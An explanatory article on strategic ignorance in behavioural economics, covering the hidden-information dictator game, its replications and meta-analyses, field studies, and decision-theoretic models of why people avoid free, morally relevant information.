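# Strategic ignorance and moral wiggle room: avoiding morally relevant information

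## The hidden-information experiment

Strategic ignorance means declining available information because having it would make a preferred action harder to take, usually for reasons of conscience or reputation. *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013) gives the example of the energy company Enron, whose top executives told its lawyers not to inquire into its accounting practices and later argued at trial that their ignorance of any fraud should clear them. Nobody can say what those executives would have done if they had known the facts, and real cases usually have this problem. A laboratory experiment avoids it by showing the facts to one group of people and letting another group choose whether to see them.

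Most later work copies the experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Participants could learn, with one free click, whether the choice that paid them more would hurt or help a stranger. Of those given this offer, 44% chose without clicking, and most of them took the larger payment. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) lists willful ignorance, deliberate ignorance and information avoidance as equivalent names for this behaviour.

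### The dictator game and its binary version

The hidden-information experiment adapts the dictator game, a standard tool of experimental economics. One participant, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with a second participant, the recipient, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it, but dictators give away about 20 to 30 percent on average, according to *Behavioral Biases in Information Acquisition* (Feiler 2007), a doctoral thesis that reran and extended the hidden-information experiment.

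Some economists had proposed that this generosity arises because people enjoy the act of giving. Others proposed that people care about who ends up with how much and, for instance, dislike unequal results. Dana, Weber and Kuang wanted to know whether giving in the laboratory shows a concern for outcomes at all.

In this experiment, the dictator has only two options. Option A pays the dictator $6 and option B pays $5. The recipient's payoff depends on which of two payoff tables applies.

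| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets in the conflict state | Recipient gets in the aligned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the conflict state, option A pays the dictator $1 more than the alternative but pays the recipient $4 less. In the aligned state, A pays both of them more, so the dictator faces no trade-off.

One group of dictators played the full-information baseline, in which they saw the conflict state's payoffs before choosing. Another group played the hidden-information treatment. They knew their own payoffs and that the two states were equally likely, but not which state applied. They could click a button on the screen to find out for free, or ignore it and choose A or B without knowing.

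The experimenters matched dictators and recipients at random, each pair played once, and nobody learned whom they had played with. Grossman and van der Weele point out that other participants also couldn't see whether a dictator had clicked. Dictators therefore had very little reputation with others to protect.

### What the dictators did

Larson and Capra (2009) reprint the original paper's results state by state in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title as the original. Feiler gives enough of the head counts to calculate the rest.

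| Group | Took A | Took B |
|---|---|---|
| Full-information baseline (19 dictators) | 5 | 14 |
| Conflict state, looked (8) | 2 | 6 |
| Conflict state, did not look (8) | 8 | 0 |
| Aligned state, looked (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Aligned state, did not look (6) | 4 | 2 |

With the facts in plain view, 26% of dictators chose selfishly. In the hidden-information treatment 14 of 32 dictators did not look, which is the ignorance rate of 44%. Twelve of those 14 took A. (Accounts of the experiment sometimes report that everyone who stayed ignorant chose selfishly. That holds only for the eight who happened to be in the conflict state, and they had no way of knowing they were in it.)

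The cleanest comparison is between the baseline and the conflict state of the hidden-information treatment, because the payoffs are identical. In the baseline, 5 of 19 dictators chose A, the selfish option, compared with 10 of 16 in the conflict state. At the baseline's rate, about four of those 16 would have chosen A.

By a broader count, 17 of the 32 (53%) did something that a person who wanted the fair outcome would not do. That is about twice the share that chose selfishly in the baseline. Fourteen of the 17 did not look. Two looked, saw that A would leave the recipient with $1, and chose it anyway. One looked, saw that A was better for both players, and chose B.

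### Why this is a puzzle

A dictator who chooses B in the baseline gives up $1 so that the recipient gets $4 more. In the hidden-information treatment, if she looks and acts on what she sees, she picks B in the conflict state and A in the aligned state. The recipient gets $5 either way, and she averages $5.50. If she takes A without looking, she gets $6 for certain and the recipient averages $3. Looking therefore costs her 50 cents on average and brings the recipient an average of $2 more. These amounts are half those in the baseline, so the recipient still gains four times what she gives up.

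Clicking also doesn't commit her to anything, since she can still take A after seeing the conflict state. So if she cares only about how much money each of them ends up with, she should want to click, because a free click cannot leave her worse off and will leave her better off whenever she learns from it that the recipient needs her help.

A thoroughly selfish dictator takes A in both states, so he has no use for the information and may or may not click. But more dictators chose not to look than seem to have been selfish. If the baseline is a fair guide, about a quarter of the 32 dictators, or eight, would have chosen selfishly with full information. Even if all eight skipped the click, six others did too.

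In *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, Spiekermann (2013) concludes that the result refutes theories of giving based only on preferences over distributions. The logic seems right for anyone who would pay to help when informed but declines to look. The number of such people is less certain, because the groups were small and different people played the two versions, so the baseline may by chance have drawn more generous dictators. Feiler raises this objection and adds that the original data cannot show whether any particular dictator who didn't look would have been fair in the baseline or would have taken A regardless.

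In her own experiment, the same 54 students played both versions. Most of those who chose selfishly without looking also chose selfishly when they could see the payoffs. But some who chose the equitable option when the payoffs were visible didn't click to reveal them when they were hidden. Plain selfishness therefore probably accounts for a good part of the 44%, and the puzzling behaviour for the rest.

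Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people behave fairly in the baseline mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others, and they call the preference for fairness "illusory" in their subtitle. Spiekermann, drawing on work with Arne Weiss, suggests a milder reading, in which some dictators think fairness demands a sacrifice only when they are certain that the selfish choice does harm, and that under uncertainty they may in good conscience look after themselves. Such people do care about fairness but have a lenient view of what it requires. This is somewhat plausible, because if a dictator has not looked, A and B each give the recipient $3 on average, so taking the extra dollar looks harmless. But it does not explain why a person with this view should feel no duty to find out, when finding out takes one click. Spiekermann himself holds that people are obliged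 to inquire when the evidence is easy to get and would help them act better.

### Wiggle room without hidden payoffs

These dictators were using moral wiggle room, a term from the paper's title for any feature of a situation that lets a person act selfishly with less guilt or less damage to their reputation. Hidden payoffs are one source of it, and Dana, Weber and Kuang tested two others in which the dictator knew all the payoffs.

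The first treatment paired two dictators with one recipient. The unequal split happened only if both dictators chose it, so either could secure the equal split alone. Regner (2016) reports in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* that more dictators chose selfishly than in the baseline. The second dictator should not make someone who cares about outcomes more selfish, because their choice either makes no difference, if the other dictator chooses fairly, or decides the outcome, just as it does in the baseline. Adding a second dictator changes only who is to blame for a bad result.

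The other treatment used a timer. A single dictator faced the baseline's choice, but a computer could cut in at a random moment and pick one of the two options with equal probability. The recipient could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had decided. Regner, who copied the timer's settings, reports an average cut-off of four seconds with very little variation. Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues (2010), who also reused the treatment in *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room*, considered that ample time for anyone who wanted to choose. Even so, the computer cut off 7 of 29 dictators. Of the 22 who did choose, 12 (55%) took the selfish option, compared with 26% in the baseline.

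These two groups probably had different motives. The 12 who chose selfishly in time could avoid blame, because a recipient who got $1 couldn't tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen, though the dictators themselves knew. The seven who ran out of time are harder to explain. Waiting replaces a free choice with a coin flip between the same two options, and for anyone who cares only about results, that can't be better than picking the option they prefer. It does give the dictator an even chance of the extra dollar without having chosen it. Van der Weele and colleagues interpret the waiting as a way of protecting one's self-image, but seven people is a small sample, and some of them may just have been slow.

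The hidden-information treatment has attracted much more follow-up work than either of these. It is closer to the case of the dictators who waited than to that of the dictators who chose in time. Dictators in this treatment can choose to leave their own knowledge incomplete.

### Costly learning and self-deception

People often fail to learn things for reasons unrelated to strategic ignorance, most commonly because learning takes time, effort or money. A shopper who doesn't trace the factory behind every shirt may have better things to do, but would read the answer with interest if someone provided it. In strategic ignorance, people avoid information because of how it would affect their later choice, so they still have a reason to avoid it when it is free and takes no effort to learn.

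Larson and Capra saw three possible drawbacks to clicking to reveal the recipient's payoffs. Clicking took a small effort, it delayed payment, and dictators who did nothing stayed ignorant by default. The default matters because people tend to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful omission. Larson and Capra therefore replaced the computer with two paper folders, one labelled as revealing the recipient's payoffs and the other as not revealing them. Each dictator had to open one of the two, so both choices required an act and took the same effort and time. The procedure also kept each dictator's choice secret from the experimenters.

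Slightly more than half of the dictators opened the folder that kept them ignorant. The fair option's share fell from 78% in the baseline to 22% in the conflict state. Ignorance does not account for the whole drop, because most of the few dictators who looked in the conflict state also chose the selfish option. The experiment was also very small, with 54 students, half of them recipients. It is still a fairly convincing test of whether the effort of clicking explains the original result. Feiler controlled for time differently. Her software accepted no choice until 30 seconds had passed, so nobody could finish sooner by not looking.

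People who pay to stay uninformed are better evidence of strategic ignorance, because a wish to save money or effort cannot explain their choice. Grossman and van der Weele found some people who did this in a version of the game that varied the price of the information.

Self-deception is different because the person has the relevant facts and bends his view of them. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist James Konow that shows self-deception almost in isolation. Each participant stuffed ten letters into envelopes. Konow credited the dictators with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the recipients with 25 to 45 cents, and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. The dictators then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average.

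In an unannounced second round, Konow had each dictator divide money between two other people in the same position as the first pair. The dictators had nothing to gain, but they still tended to favour the person with the higher rate. A control group who had never divided money for themselves split it equally. Some dictators had apparently convinced themselves that the arbitrary rate mattered. They had all the information, but their idea of what was fair had changed.

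A dictator who doesn't press the button need not believe anything false. She can know that there is an even chance her choice costs the recipient $4, and when Feiler debriefed her participants, she found that they did believe the odds they had read on the screen. Outside the laboratory, strategic ignorance and self-deception tend to occur together. Spiekermann imagines a frequent flyer who avoids figures on the emissions from flying but likes to hear that planes are becoming more efficient. Avoiding the figures is strategic ignorance. The flyer can then go on for years comfortably believing that flying does little harm. That belief is self-deception, and it would be much harder to sustain for someone who had seen the figures.

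## How often people decline to look, and what changes it

Dana, Weber and Kuang's ignorance rate of 44% came from only 32 dictators. Researchers have since run versions of the game with thousands of people, and the average rate has stayed close to 44%. But rates vary widely between experiments, and just moving a question to its own screen can halve them.

### The pooled estimates

The largest summary of this work is *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, which combines the results of many experiments. It covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and 56 treatment effects, each a comparison between groups who played under different conditions. Overall, 40% of participants declined to look. Participants chose altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they had to decide whether to look than when the experimenters gave them the information. In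 a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu reports the two rates as 39% and 55%.

Generosity falls by only 16 points even though 40% of people stay ignorant, because many of those who don't look would have been selfish anyway. In Vu's figures, participants who chose to look were 7 points more likely to be generous than participants in the full-information baseline, which makes about 62%. So out of 100 dictators in the conflict state, roughly 60 look and 37 of those choose generously, accounting for nearly all of the 39 generous choices.

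In the baseline, where the payoffs are on the screen from the start, 55 out of 100 people would choose generously. When the payoffs are hidden, 60 look, and 37 of them choose generously. If those 60 would have chosen the same way in the baseline, the other 18 generous choices must come from the 40 who declined to look, so a little under half of the people who stay ignorant would have been generous had they known. The original experiment suggests a similar share, since at least six of the 14 dictators who stayed ignorant were probably not purely selfish.

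*Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?* (Reynolds, 2023) includes experiments in which participants made a choice that affected both themselves and another party, the game had both a conflict state and an aligned state, and participants either knew the consequences or could choose whether to learn them. Twenty-two articles met these conditions. Eight were unpublished, which is a useful safeguard because journals tend to prefer experiments that find an effect, and a summary of published work alone would probably exaggerate it.

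*Willful Ignorance*, an earlier version of the analysis, covered a different set of 34 papers, selected from 3,255 records. It put the ignorance rate at 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 44%. The team found no clear difference in the size of the shift towards selfish choices by country, by whether participants were students, or by whether a journal had published the work.

The result for countries is weak evidence about the rest of the world, because the countries studied were so similar. Reynolds reports that most of the studies in the final sample took place in Germany and the United States, and the others in Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

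The pooled data also cannot show how many individuals change their behaviour when they get the chance not to know, because every study in the sample compared different groups of people. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) reports an experiment that partly fills this gap. Its 878 participants, all from the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, divided money between themselves and a charity twice, once when they could see the charity's payoffs and once when they had to click to see them.

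About 61% of participants chose generously both when they could see the payoffs and when the payoffs were hidden, and 19% chose selfishly both times. Another 17% were generous only when they could see the payoffs, and 3% only when the payoffs were hidden. The ignorance rate was only 22.5%, and generous choices fell by 12 points. Tho Pesch and colleagues suspect their design lowered the ignorance rate. The study ran over several days, participants looked more often in the later rounds, and those who dropped out were less generous than those who stayed.

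Grossman and Hua reviewed 14 published studies that used the original game or a close variant, and found ignorance rates from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%. In 11 of the studies, more than a third of participants stayed ignorant. Across all 14, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) did. Grossman and Hua drew the studies from Vu and colleagues' list, so their review is not an independent check on the meta-analysis. It is mainly useful for showing how widely the rate varies, because a researcher who runs the game once could easily conclude that strategic ignorance is rare, or that it is the normal response.

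### Defaults, buttons and screens

In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Grossman (2014) varied the original game's default, which was ignorance. When dictators had to click to see the payoffs, 45% stayed ignorant. The share was 25% when they had to click either to see the payoffs or to leave them hidden, and 3% when the payoffs appeared unless they clicked to keep them hidden.

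Some of this could be inertia, since people often leave a default alone. But Grossman and Hua point out that participants readily click past the same default when ignorance would not give them an excuse for a selfish choice. They conclude that ignorance serves a purpose in the game, and that it is a weaker excuse when people have to choose it openly.

Larson and Capra's double-blind experiment does not fit this pattern, because slightly more than half of the dictators stayed ignorant even though they had to make an active choice between the two folders. The experiment was so small that the true rate could be a good deal lower. Secrecy may also have made a difference, since openly choosing ignorance may be less embarrassing when not even the experimenters can trace the choice. Either way, forcing people to choose does not reliably make them look.

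The layout of the screen can matter as much as the default. In the standard version, the button that reveals the payoffs appears on the same screen as options A and B, and a dictator can pick an option without giving the button much thought. Grossman, Hua and colleagues (2025) compared this with a version in which dictators first decided whether to look and then chose between A and B on a separate screen. *I Didn't Know Either* (Hua, 2025) reports that the ignorance rate was about 70% with the standard layout and about 30% with separate screens, although ignorance was the default in both.

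However, Grossman had tried both layouts in his study of defaults and found nearly identical rates. Grossman and Hua treat the discrepancy as unexplained. They add that in pilot studies, small changes in the wording of the question had large effects on how many people looked.

These results suggest that the ignorance rate depends on the situation and is not a fixed human tendency. The figure of 40% to 45% applies to a game in which looking takes a small deliberate step and nothing draws attention to it. Many situations outside the laboratory are similar, but people who have to answer "do you want to know?" will probably say yes more often.

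### Thinking about what others do

Hua tested whether people look more when they believe others do. The study recruited 1,020 participants in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Each first tried a mock version of the screen and guessed what share of earlier dictators had looked at the payoffs. Hua then told some participants that 70% of people in a similar study had stayed ignorant, told others that 30% or 10% had, and gave a control group no figure. Then everyone played the game as dictator.

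In the control group, 32% stayed ignorant. The average was 62% in an earlier experiment by Grossman, Hua and colleagues, which used the same platform and almost the same screens but did not ask participants to guess how others behaved. Asking people to think about others' behaviour, without giving them any information, may therefore have cut strategic ignorance by 30 percentage points.

This comparison is between two studies, though, and Hua had not planned it in advance. The participants had also practised on the mock screen, which could have made them more attentive. Hua checked this against another Prolific experiment with a practice round but no guessing, and the rate there was 60%. That makes practice an unlikely explanation, although the recipients in that experiment were charities. The result seems promising, but the next step is to assign people at random to guess or not. The abstract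 of Hua's July 2025 revision left this finding out and focused on the feedback, which Hua did assign at random.

The feedback had a smaller effect. Dictators who heard that 70% had stayed ignorant were 8 percentage points more likely to do so than those who heard 30% or 10%, and 12 points more likely than those who heard 10%. Much of the effect came from the 206 people who had expected most others to stay ignorant. Among them, hearing that only 10% had done so lowered the ignorance rate by about 20 points.

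Hua also looked for signs that people exaggerate how common ignorance is to excuse their own. Half of the participants knew from the start that they would be dictators, and the other half found out only after guessing how common ignorance was. The two groups' guesses were about the same, so there was no sign that people exaggerated to excuse themselves.

### Experiments with little or no effect

In some settings hardly anyone declines to look. In *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (Balafoutas, Sandakov and Zhuravleva, 2021), 480 students in Russia played a game about a government contract. Each group had a public official, two firms and a citizen. The firms did timed sums, and each could offer the official a bribe. The official awarded the contract and kept the winner's bribe, while the citizen's income depended on how well the winning firm did its sums. The official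 faced a conflict whenever the worse firm offered the larger bribe.

Half of the officials saw both firms' scores, while the other half saw only the bribes and could click to reveal the scores. Officials given this choice left the scores hidden in only 25 of 300 decisions (8.3%). They took the higher bribe in 22 of those 25, so ignorance went with selfishness here too, though it was rare. Officials who faced a conflict took the higher bribe about half the time, whether or not they could avoid seeing the scores. Most of those who acted corruptly therefore knew how their choice would affect the citizen.

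Balafoutas and colleagues offer two explanations. The instructions explicitly mentioned officials and bribes, and such a serious subject may have made people want all the facts. Or people may have felt too little shame about taking bribes to need an excuse. The firms and citizens expected 85% of officials to take the higher bribe when there was a conflict, while only 54% did. The second explanation is attractive because it follows from the idea behind the original experiment, that moral wiggle room is useful only to people who would feel bad without it. The natural test would be to run the game in a country where people expect officials to be honest, but nobody has done this yet.

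The study's ignorance rate of 8.3% is clearly low, but its finding that hidden scores did not increase bribe-taking is less certain. The experiment could reliably detect only an increase of about 19 points or more, so it could have missed an increase of 15.6 points, the average effect in the meta-analysis.

Trust games have also produced null results. In a trust game, one player hands money to a second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Hua cites van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, who found that people went on repaying kindness even when they had moral wiggle room. Perhaps people who have just received a favour feel obliged to return it even when they have an excuse not to. The wiggle room in this study came from the timer, not from hidden payoffs, so the result shows a limit on how far people exploit excuses but is only indirect evidence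 about whether they look.

Grossman and Hua list further null effects in Norwegian samples and in donation settings. One of Hua's three feedback messages used a rate of about 10%, which comes from an experiment by Lind, Nyborg and Pauls (2019) with a different kind of participant and recipient.

### Allies, opponents and voters

Two larger experiments help explain why the effect of hiding the payoffs differs so much between settings. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024), in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, had 1,698 Democrats and Republicans play the game online on the day before the 2022 US midterm elections and on election day. The selfish option paid the participant $1.80 and, in the conflict state, left the partner with $0.30. The fair option paid both $1.50. Some participants knew their partner supported the same party, some knew their partner supported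 the other party, and some did not know which party their partner supported.

When participants could see the payoffs, they were about twice as likely to be selfish towards an opponent as towards an ally. When the payoffs were hidden, about two-thirds chose not to look, whether their partner was an ally or an opponent. Hiding the payoffs therefore hurt allies more than opponents.

In Momsen and Ohndorf's *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* (2022), participants' choices affected the climate instead of a recipient. The 376 participants in Innsbruck chose between options that differed in their own payment and in how much the experimenters would spend on carbon offsets, which fund cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Some chose alone, as if buying a product. Others voted in groups of three or 11, and the rest chose knowing that the computer would carry out the decision of one group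 member in three. Participants paid a token amount to reveal the offset, but the experimenters cancelled out this charge by rounding up the payments.

The table gives the share of selfish choices in the conflict state for both experiments. The climate figures cover the rounds in which the greener option cost relatively little.

| Setting | Full-information baseline | Hidden information | Rise in points |
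|---|---|---|---|
| Partner from the same party | 19.5% | 51.6% | 32.1 |
| Partner's party unknown | 27.9% | 49.5% | 21.6 |
| Partner from the other party | 40.2% | 61.2% | 21.0 |
| Climate, choosing alone | 37.7% | 61.6% | 23.9 |
| Climate, voting in a group of 11 | 40.5% | 64.5% | 24.0 |
| Climate, one of three decides at random | 48.6% | 63.3% | 14.7 |
| Climate, voting in a group of three | 56.6% | 65.9% | 9.3 |

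The baselines range from about 20% to 57%, but with hidden information every group ends up between 49% and 66%. In each experiment, the groups that were most generous when fully informed tended to change the most. Across all rounds, Momsen and Ohndorf found a statistically clear effect only for people choosing alone and for groups of 11. They suggest that people in the other two settings were already so selfish that an excuse could make little difference. The same probably holds for the rounds in which the greener option cost more, where roughly 70% or more chose selfishly even when fully informed. A null result can therefore mean either that people are too principled to use an excuse or that they would choose selfishly without one.

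The extra effect for political allies is less certain than the general rise. It was about 13 points after Robbett and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Almost all of it came from Republicans, while Democrats became more selfish by similar amounts towards allies and opponents.

The recipient's stake seems to have little influence on whether people look. When Balafoutas and colleagues doubled the effect of the firms' scores on the citizen's income, officials revealed the scores in 91% of rounds, compared with 93% before. They also cite an experiment by van der Weele in which the share of people who chose not to look ranged from 6% to 31% as the costs and benefits changed, but the size of the other person's possible gain made little difference. The dictator's own costs matter more. Grossman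 and Hua report that people are more willing to look when the information costs less and when acting fairly would cost them less. If people looked in order to help, one would expect the recipient's stake to matter at least as much as their own costs.

### Outside the laboratory

Evidence from daily life is harder to interpret because it usually lacks a comparison group that was given full information. Someone who scrolls past a story about refugees may want to avoid feeling obliged to help, but she may also be busy or uninterested. To make a good case for avoidance, a study would have to show that people turn away more when the information would make them feel obliged to do more.

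Grossman and Hua list refugee aid among the real settings where researchers have documented strategic ignorance, citing a study of the refugee crisis by Freddi (2021). Lack of interest is especially hard to rule out as a reason for avoiding news about refugees, since most people skip most news. They also cite work by D'Adda and colleagues (2018) on heavy use of air conditioning. Heavy users who avoid information about its effects may be protecting themselves from guilt, or they may simply care little about emissions, which would lead them to use more cooling and give them less reason to read about it. A link between heavy use and avoiding information would not show which explanation is right.

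The evidence on meat is somewhat better, because several researchers have tried to address lack of interest directly. Tho Pesch and colleagues cite research in which people who care about animal welfare still ignored information about how meat is produced. If their concern is sincere, this counts against indifference as the explanation. Droz and colleagues (2025) asked whether eating meat causes people to avoid information about its harms. Grossman and Hua describe the results as mixed and warn that the conclusions of such studies can depend on design details.

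Studies of shoppers have found mixed evidence of strategic ignorance. According to *Willful Ignorance*, Ehrich and Irwin (2005) found that consumers who express ethical concerns often do not ask about labour practices or environmental protection. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a study by Felgendreher that found very little sign of strategic ignorance among people buying ethically certified products.

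## When free information can have negative value

The dictators' behaviour is puzzling because free information should never hurt a person who cares only about results. This is a theorem of decision theory, and it depends on a few assumptions. If people decline information deliberately, rather than from indifference or by mistake, at least one of those assumptions must not hold for them.

### The theorem

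Economists usually credit the result to the statistician David Blackwell, and philosophers to a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

The value of information is the expected payoff of choosing after learning it, minus the expected payoff of choosing without it. Free information provably never has a negative value for someone who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

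To see why, suppose a dictator thinks the conflict state has probability p. The expected payoff of each option is a weighted average of its payoffs in the two states, so plotting it against p gives a straight line. Without further information, the best expected payoff she can get is V(p), the height of the higher line at p. The highest of several straight lines forms a convex curve, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on the curve never passes below it.

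Now suppose she is about to learn something that will move her belief to q with probability w, or to r with probability 1 − w. She cannot expect evidence to push her belief in a particular direction, so q and r must average out to p. Her expected payoff from learning first is the same weighted average of V(q) and V(r). That average lies on the straight line joining two points of the curve, directly above p, and so

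w V(q) + (1 − w) V(r) ≥ V(p).

The argument works for any number of options, states and possible findings. If she looks and then does what she would have done anyway, she is exactly as well off as if she hadn't looked, and looking also lets her switch if she learns that another option is better.

### What it implies for the dictators

Suppose a dictator's utility is her own payoff plus λ times the recipient's, where λ measures how much she cares about the recipient. In the conflict state, option A gives her 6 + λ and option B gives her 5 + 5λ, so she prefers B if λ is above 1/4. In the aligned state she prefers A, whatever her λ. If she doesn't find out which state she is in, A is worth 6 + 3λ on average and B is worth 5 + 3λ, so she takes A.

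Looking therefore helps her only if it reveals the conflict state, which happens half the time, and only if she then switches to B, which gains her 4λ − 1. The value of looking is

½ max(0, 4λ − 1).

For a dictator with λ = 0.5, the payoffs in utility are:

| Plan | Conflict state | Aligned state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A without looking | 6.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Take B without looking | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
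| Look, then take the better option | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |

Looking is worth 0.5 to her, as much as 50 cents of her own money. A hint would be worth less, because she would switch to B only if she thought the conflict state more than 75% likely. A hint that moved her estimate to either 40% or 60% would be worth nothing, and one that moved it to either 10% or 90% would be worth 0.3, so neither would harm her.

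Looking has positive value for dictators who would choose B in the full-information baseline and no value for selfish dictators, so only selfish dictators should ever stay ignorant. In the original experiment, more dictators stayed ignorant than seem to have been selfish.

In the pooled data, the ignorance rate is less clear-cut evidence against the theory. In Vu's figures, slightly fewer people stayed ignorant than chose selfishly with full information, so everyone who declined to look could have been selfish. The fall in generosity when payoffs were hidden is better evidence. If only selfish people had declined to look, hiding the payoffs would not have reduced generosity in the conflict state, because everyone willing to choose B would have looked and chosen it.

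Changing the utility formula wouldn't solve the problem either. A dictator who disliked inequality, or who cared about the recipient only up to a point, would assign different utilities to the pairs of payoffs, but the theorem would still apply to her.

### Four ways the theorem can fail

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the theorem's presuppositions. Four of them matter for strategic ignorance.

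- Utility depends on what happens and not on what the person believes. This fails for someone who dreads bad news for its own sake, or who wants to go on thinking well of herself.
- The person who chooses after learning has the same priorities as the person who decided whether to learn. If her later self will choose differently, she can no longer count on doing what she would have done anyway.
- Nobody else responds to what she knows. A manager who has read a safety report may be easier to blame than one who hasn't.
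- Learning leaves all her options open. If a rule forbids an action once she thinks it likely enough to do harm, then learning can take that action away from her.

The second assumption has attracted an especially well-developed theory, which began with smoking and other temptations and not with generosity.

### Ignorance as self-discipline

*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) studies a person who enjoys something now that may harm him later, and who can learn the size of the risk for free. He is present-biased, meaning he gives the present extra weight over all later times. He knows this but cannot bind his future self.

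*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2021) restates the model simply enough to work through. Suppose a man can smoke today and again tomorrow. Each time, smoking gives him 1 unit of pleasure immediately and, with probability θ, causes 3 units of harm two periods later. He counts everything after today at half its value.

Smoking today is then worth 1 − 1.5θ to him, so he smokes if the risk is below 2/3. Tomorrow he will reason the same way. But today he discounts the pleasure of smoking tomorrow and the harm it would cause equally, because both lie in the future, so he wants his future self to abstain whenever the risk is above 1/3.

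Smoking on both days is worth 1.5 − 3θ to him today, which is negative if the risk θ is above 1/2. So if he knows the risk is between 1/2 and 2/3, he smokes on both days, although even by his impatient preferences today he would be better off not smoking at all.

Now suppose that his risk is equally likely to be 60% or 90%. If he doesn't find out which, he acts on the average of 75%, abstains on both days and gets 0. If he finds out that it is 90%, he still abstains and gets 0. If he finds out that it is 60%, he smokes on both days and gets −0.3. The free information is therefore worth −0.15 to him on average.

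The information has negative value because he cannot bind his future self. If he could, he would respond to the 60% figure by smoking today and abstaining tomorrow, for a payoff of 0.1, and the same information would be worth +0.05.

The proof breaks down because his payoff now depends on what his two selves will actually do, not on the best available plan. This payoff falls to −0.5 as the risk approaches 2/3 and then jumps to 0 when he starts to abstain, so it is not a convex function of the risk.

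In the original model, the person gathers evidence a little at a time. He may stop once his estimate of the risk is just high enough to keep him abstaining, for fear that more evidence will lower it. He never stops early to smoke, because more evidence could only confirm that choice or give him a reason to quit. Carrillo and Mariotti show that strategic ignorance leaves each of his successive selves better off than complete learning would.

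Complete ignorance is rarely the patient's best option, however. Mariotti and his later co-authors asked what a well-meaning doctor who knew the exact risk should tell such a patient, and concluded that the doctor should simply warn him if the risk is above some cut-off. In their worked example, the patient knows only that his risk is equally likely to be any value between some minimum and 100%, and the best cut-off is 50%. The table gives his expected payoff.

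| Lowest possible risk | Told nothing | Told the exact risk | Told only whether it is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 20% | −0.300 | 0.117 | 0.169 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.044 | 0.025 |

The warning works because it groups people whose risk is between 50% and 67%, who would smoke if they knew the figure, with people at higher risk. The group's average risk is 75%, which is high enough to make all of them abstain. In the last row, the patient is better off hearing nothing than hearing the exact figure, and better off still hearing the warning.

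This is a convincing account of how a rational person could refuse free information, but it does not fit the dictators as it stands. The smoker stays ignorant to resist temptation, whereas dictators who don't look usually take the extra dollar.

To make it fit, one has to reverse the roles, so that the greedier self decides whether to look. A dictator might have a λ of 0.1 now but expect to feel much more sympathy, and to choose B, once she sees that the recipient would otherwise get only $1. Looking is worth ½(4λ − 1) to her present self, without the maximum, because she no longer controls the later choice. That comes to −0.3, so she would pay up to 30 cents not to look.

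Some people cross the street to avoid a charity collector because they know they would give. But in the experiment only seconds separate the click from the choice, so seeing the number would have to change a participant's priorities almost at once. That is possible, but it seems a lot to assume about ordinary people playing for a dollar.

### Duty that grows with knowledge

In *I Don't Want to Hear About it* (Nyborg 2008, published in a journal in 2011), information can have negative value even though people's priorities don't change. The paper models people deciding how much to give to a good cause. A duty-oriented person compares what she gives with what she thinks she ought to give, and feels worse the further she falls short. She thinks she ought to give whatever amount would be best if everyone gave it, so the more good she believes a contribution does, the more she thinks she ought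 to give.

If she starts out thinking that contributions do little good, she feels no duty to contribute and spends her money on herself with a clear conscience. Learning more can then only hurt her. Nothing changes if she finds out she was right, but if she finds out that contributions are valuable, she gives up money or feels guilty, and probably some of both. Nyborg proves that such a person would pay to avoid the information.

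The result depends on her starting belief. Someone who already feels obliged to give may or may not want the information, because she might be relieved to learn that the cause is less worthwhile than she thought.

Whether free information has negative value also depends on her motive. Nyborg compares her with a person who enjoys making a difference to others. If he doesn't yet think the cause is worth giving to, he will seek out free information about it, and would even pay something for it, because he may find a new way to be useful. Both kinds of people give more when they learn that giving does more good. An information campaign would work on her, although she would rather not hear it, but it would have no effect on him if the facts were easy to find, because he would already have looked them up.

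The model belongs more with the first of the four failures than with the second, because the woman's priorities stay the same and her beliefs affect her well-being directly. A simplified version carries over to the dictator game. Suppose that knowingly taking A in the conflict state costs a dictator g dollars' worth of guilt, while taking it without looking costs her none. That is a natural assumption in Nyborg's framework, since A and B pay the recipient the same on average. The value of looking becomes

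½ max(4λ − 1, −g).

The earlier formula now has −g in place of zero, so the value of information can be negative. A dictator with λ = 0.1 and g = 1.5 chooses B in the baseline because the guilt of taking A would outweigh the extra dollar. When the payoffs are hidden, she would pay up to 30 cents not to see them. This is the puzzling behavior in the experiment, where people who are generous when informed avoid the information. Dictators with λ above 1/4 still look and choose B.

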